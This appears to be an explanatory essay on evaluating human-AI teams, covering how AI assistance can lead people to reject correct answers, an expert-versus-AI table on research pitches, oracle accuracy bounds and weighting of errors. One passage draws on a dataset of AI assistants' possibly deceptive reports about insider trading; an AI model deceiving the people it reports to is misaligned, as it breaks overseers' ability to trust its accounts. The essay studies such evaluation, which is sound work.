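In one item, people judged which of two replies about the harmful effects of music a user had preferred. The preferred reply ended with a question about a movie the user had watched. All three unassisted people chose that reply. Gemini's assistance described the movie as an irrelevant or invented reference, and all three people who saw it chose the other reply. The item left out the earlier conversation, where the movie may have come up, so Gemini's reason was plausible but may have been wrong.

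#### How strong the evidence is

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of answers in separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. The groups were also sometimes small, with only 11 people giving the unassisted answers on the robot tasks.

The same pattern appeared with two models and two kinds of assistance, which makes it more convincing. But the two results are not fully independent, because the researchers compared both assisted groups with the same unassisted group. If the people in that group happened to be unusually good at spotting AI mistakes, both results would exaggerate the harm.

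The earlier study by Xu and colleagues also found that assistance helped mainly when the AI was right, but accuracy on the AI's mistakes rose slightly instead of falling. That study tested assistance only on items where the AI was unsure, which may have made its suggestions less convincing. A randomised experiment that recorded each person's first answer would show much more clearly how many corrections assistance prevents.

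If the harm is real, a sensible remedy is to show people evidence without the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not its answer.

### A small table of research pitches

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) compared AI with 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The researchers turned published management papers into short pitches that omitted the methods and results. The AI and the experts then judged which of four tiers of journal had published each paper. About three experts judged each pitch. The AI combined two language models that the researchers had trained on the publication records of other papers.

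For the 89 pitches on which the experts had a clear most common answer, the results were as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts right | 24 | 13 |
| Experts wrong | 32 | 20 |

The AI was right on 63% of the pitches and the experts on 42%, but the table shows that the experts were right on 13 of the 33 pitches that the AI misjudged. Both were wrong on the other 20, which is close to the roughly 19 expected if their errors were independent. At least one of them was right on 77.5% of the pitches, 14.6 percentage points more than the AI alone.

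The sample is too small to say much about the size of that gain. Thirteen out of 89 is consistent with a true share from 9% to 23%. The error correlation is 0.03, but the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.2 and 0.2.

Some of the 13 corrections could also be luck. A panel guessing at random among the four tiers would be right on about eight of the AI's 33 errors, and on 13 or more about one time in 20. The experts probably knew something that the AI did not, but this table is weak evidence for it.

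Leaving out ties also raised the oracle's accuracy. The researchers excluded 31 of their 120 pitches because the experts had no single most common answer. The published totals imply that the AI was right on 17 of those 31. If ties counted as expert errors, the oracle's accuracy over all 120 pitches would be 71.7%.

The AI matched the journal tiers more often than the experts' most common answer did, and a difference this large would be unlikely if the two were equally accurate (p = 0.007). But the AI had learned from 4,479 labelled examples, and the answer key was based on where a paper was published, not its quality, so an expert who recognised an excellent idea published in a minor journal would be marked wrong.

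### Objections to the table

#### The oracle is not a system anyone can build

Gong and colleagues describe their 77.5% as a bound calculated in retrospect, and say it does not give a rule for choosing between the answers. The oracle score also includes lucky guesses, which makes the problem more serious.

The items about which of two replies a user preferred show how misleading this can be. On the 412 such test items, people were right 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%, and the oracle reached 70.4%. Replacing the people with a coin flip would have raised the oracle's accuracy to 76.7%, because the coin would have been right on half of Sonnet's errors. But nothing distinguishes a coin's right answers from its wrong ones, so no real system could use them.

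The oracle is therefore more useful for ruling out a gain than for predicting one. If it is barely more accurate than the better partner, better ways of choosing between the answers won't help much. If it is far more accurate, the evaluator still has to test whether anyone can tell which answer to use. Comparing the human partner with a random guesser also helps show how much of the apparent gain could be luck.

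#### The cells depend on who and what is tested

Each cell describes a particular pairing under particular rules, and changing the rules can change how a team is evaluated. On the test items, groups of three people with Gemini's assistance were right 66.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for Gemini and 64.6% for unassisted groups, so the assisted groups showed complementarity. But the published figures for individuals imply that one person with the same assistance was right about 64% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini. The groups' gain came from combining three people's answers as well as from working with the AI.

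Even the program that reads the answers can affect how much AI assistance appears to help. Shi and colleagues asked people to mark four statements about a culture as true or false. Their program at first accepted only one answer format and discarded 25.8% of the unassisted responses, but fewer than 0.1% of those from people assisted by Gemini. This difference created most of the assistance's apparent benefit on these questions until the researchers corrected the program.

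These problems make it unwise to apply one study's percentages to another team, but the method is still useful. A hospital can test its own radiologists, one at a time if that is how they work, with the version of the software it uses. It will have to repeat the test after a major update, because a new version can change the figures in every category.

#### Some errors are worse than others

The table counts a false alarm and a missed tumour as one error each. In one part of the lie-detection data, raters judged whether AI assistants' reports on insider trading were deceptive. Sonnet called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly. People called two honest reports deceptive that Sonnet judged correctly, and missed four deceptive reports that Sonnet caught.

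Where people and Sonnet disagreed, people made six errors and Sonnet made 31. But if missing a deceptive report is ten times as bad as a false accusation, the weighted error total is 42 for people and 31 for Sonnet. Sonnet ranks better once a missed deception is more than about seven times as bad.

This objection is easy to address when the correct answers are known. An evaluator can make separate tables for honest and deceptive reports, or weight each error by the harm it does before adding them up. Agreeing on the weights is harder, and an evaluator who counts every error equally in a single table is still choosing weights without saying so.

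#### Complementarity may be the wrong goal

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* argues that complementarity should not be the main standard for judging teams. Measuring it requires correct answers that nobody has when making the decision, and researchers lack a developed theory of how it arises. The standard is also relative only to the team's own members. A team that is right 30% of the time achieves complementarity if its members are right 20% and 25% of the time, but no team can achieve it with an AI that is always right.

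The measure also does not account for the size of the gain or the time and effort required to achieve it. A hospital might reasonably reject a team that avoids one more error per thousand scans but takes twice as long to read them. Shi and colleagues found that assistance that slowed people considerably did not consistently make them more accurate.

The paper proposes asking instead whether a patient, manager or regulator has good reason to accept the team's answers. On this view, having outperformed both the human and the AI alone in the past is one sign that a team is reliable, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Other signs include testing under realistic conditions, training staff to recognise the AI's failures, and monitoring performance after updates.

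This is a good argument against making complementarity a requirement that teams must meet, but a weaker one against using the table. The table also gives the team's absolute number of errors, and it can help a hospital even if its radiologists and software together can't outperform the software alone. If the law requires a radiologist to sign every report, the hospital still needs to know whether she is rejecting correct advice or accepting incorrect advice.

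The paper's warning about averages does apply to the table, because a team can improve overall while getting worse for one group of patients. If the software reads older patients' scans badly and the radiologist accepts its answers too readily, improvements among younger patients could hide the harm. The hospital would need a separate table for each group, with enough scans in each to give a useful estimate.
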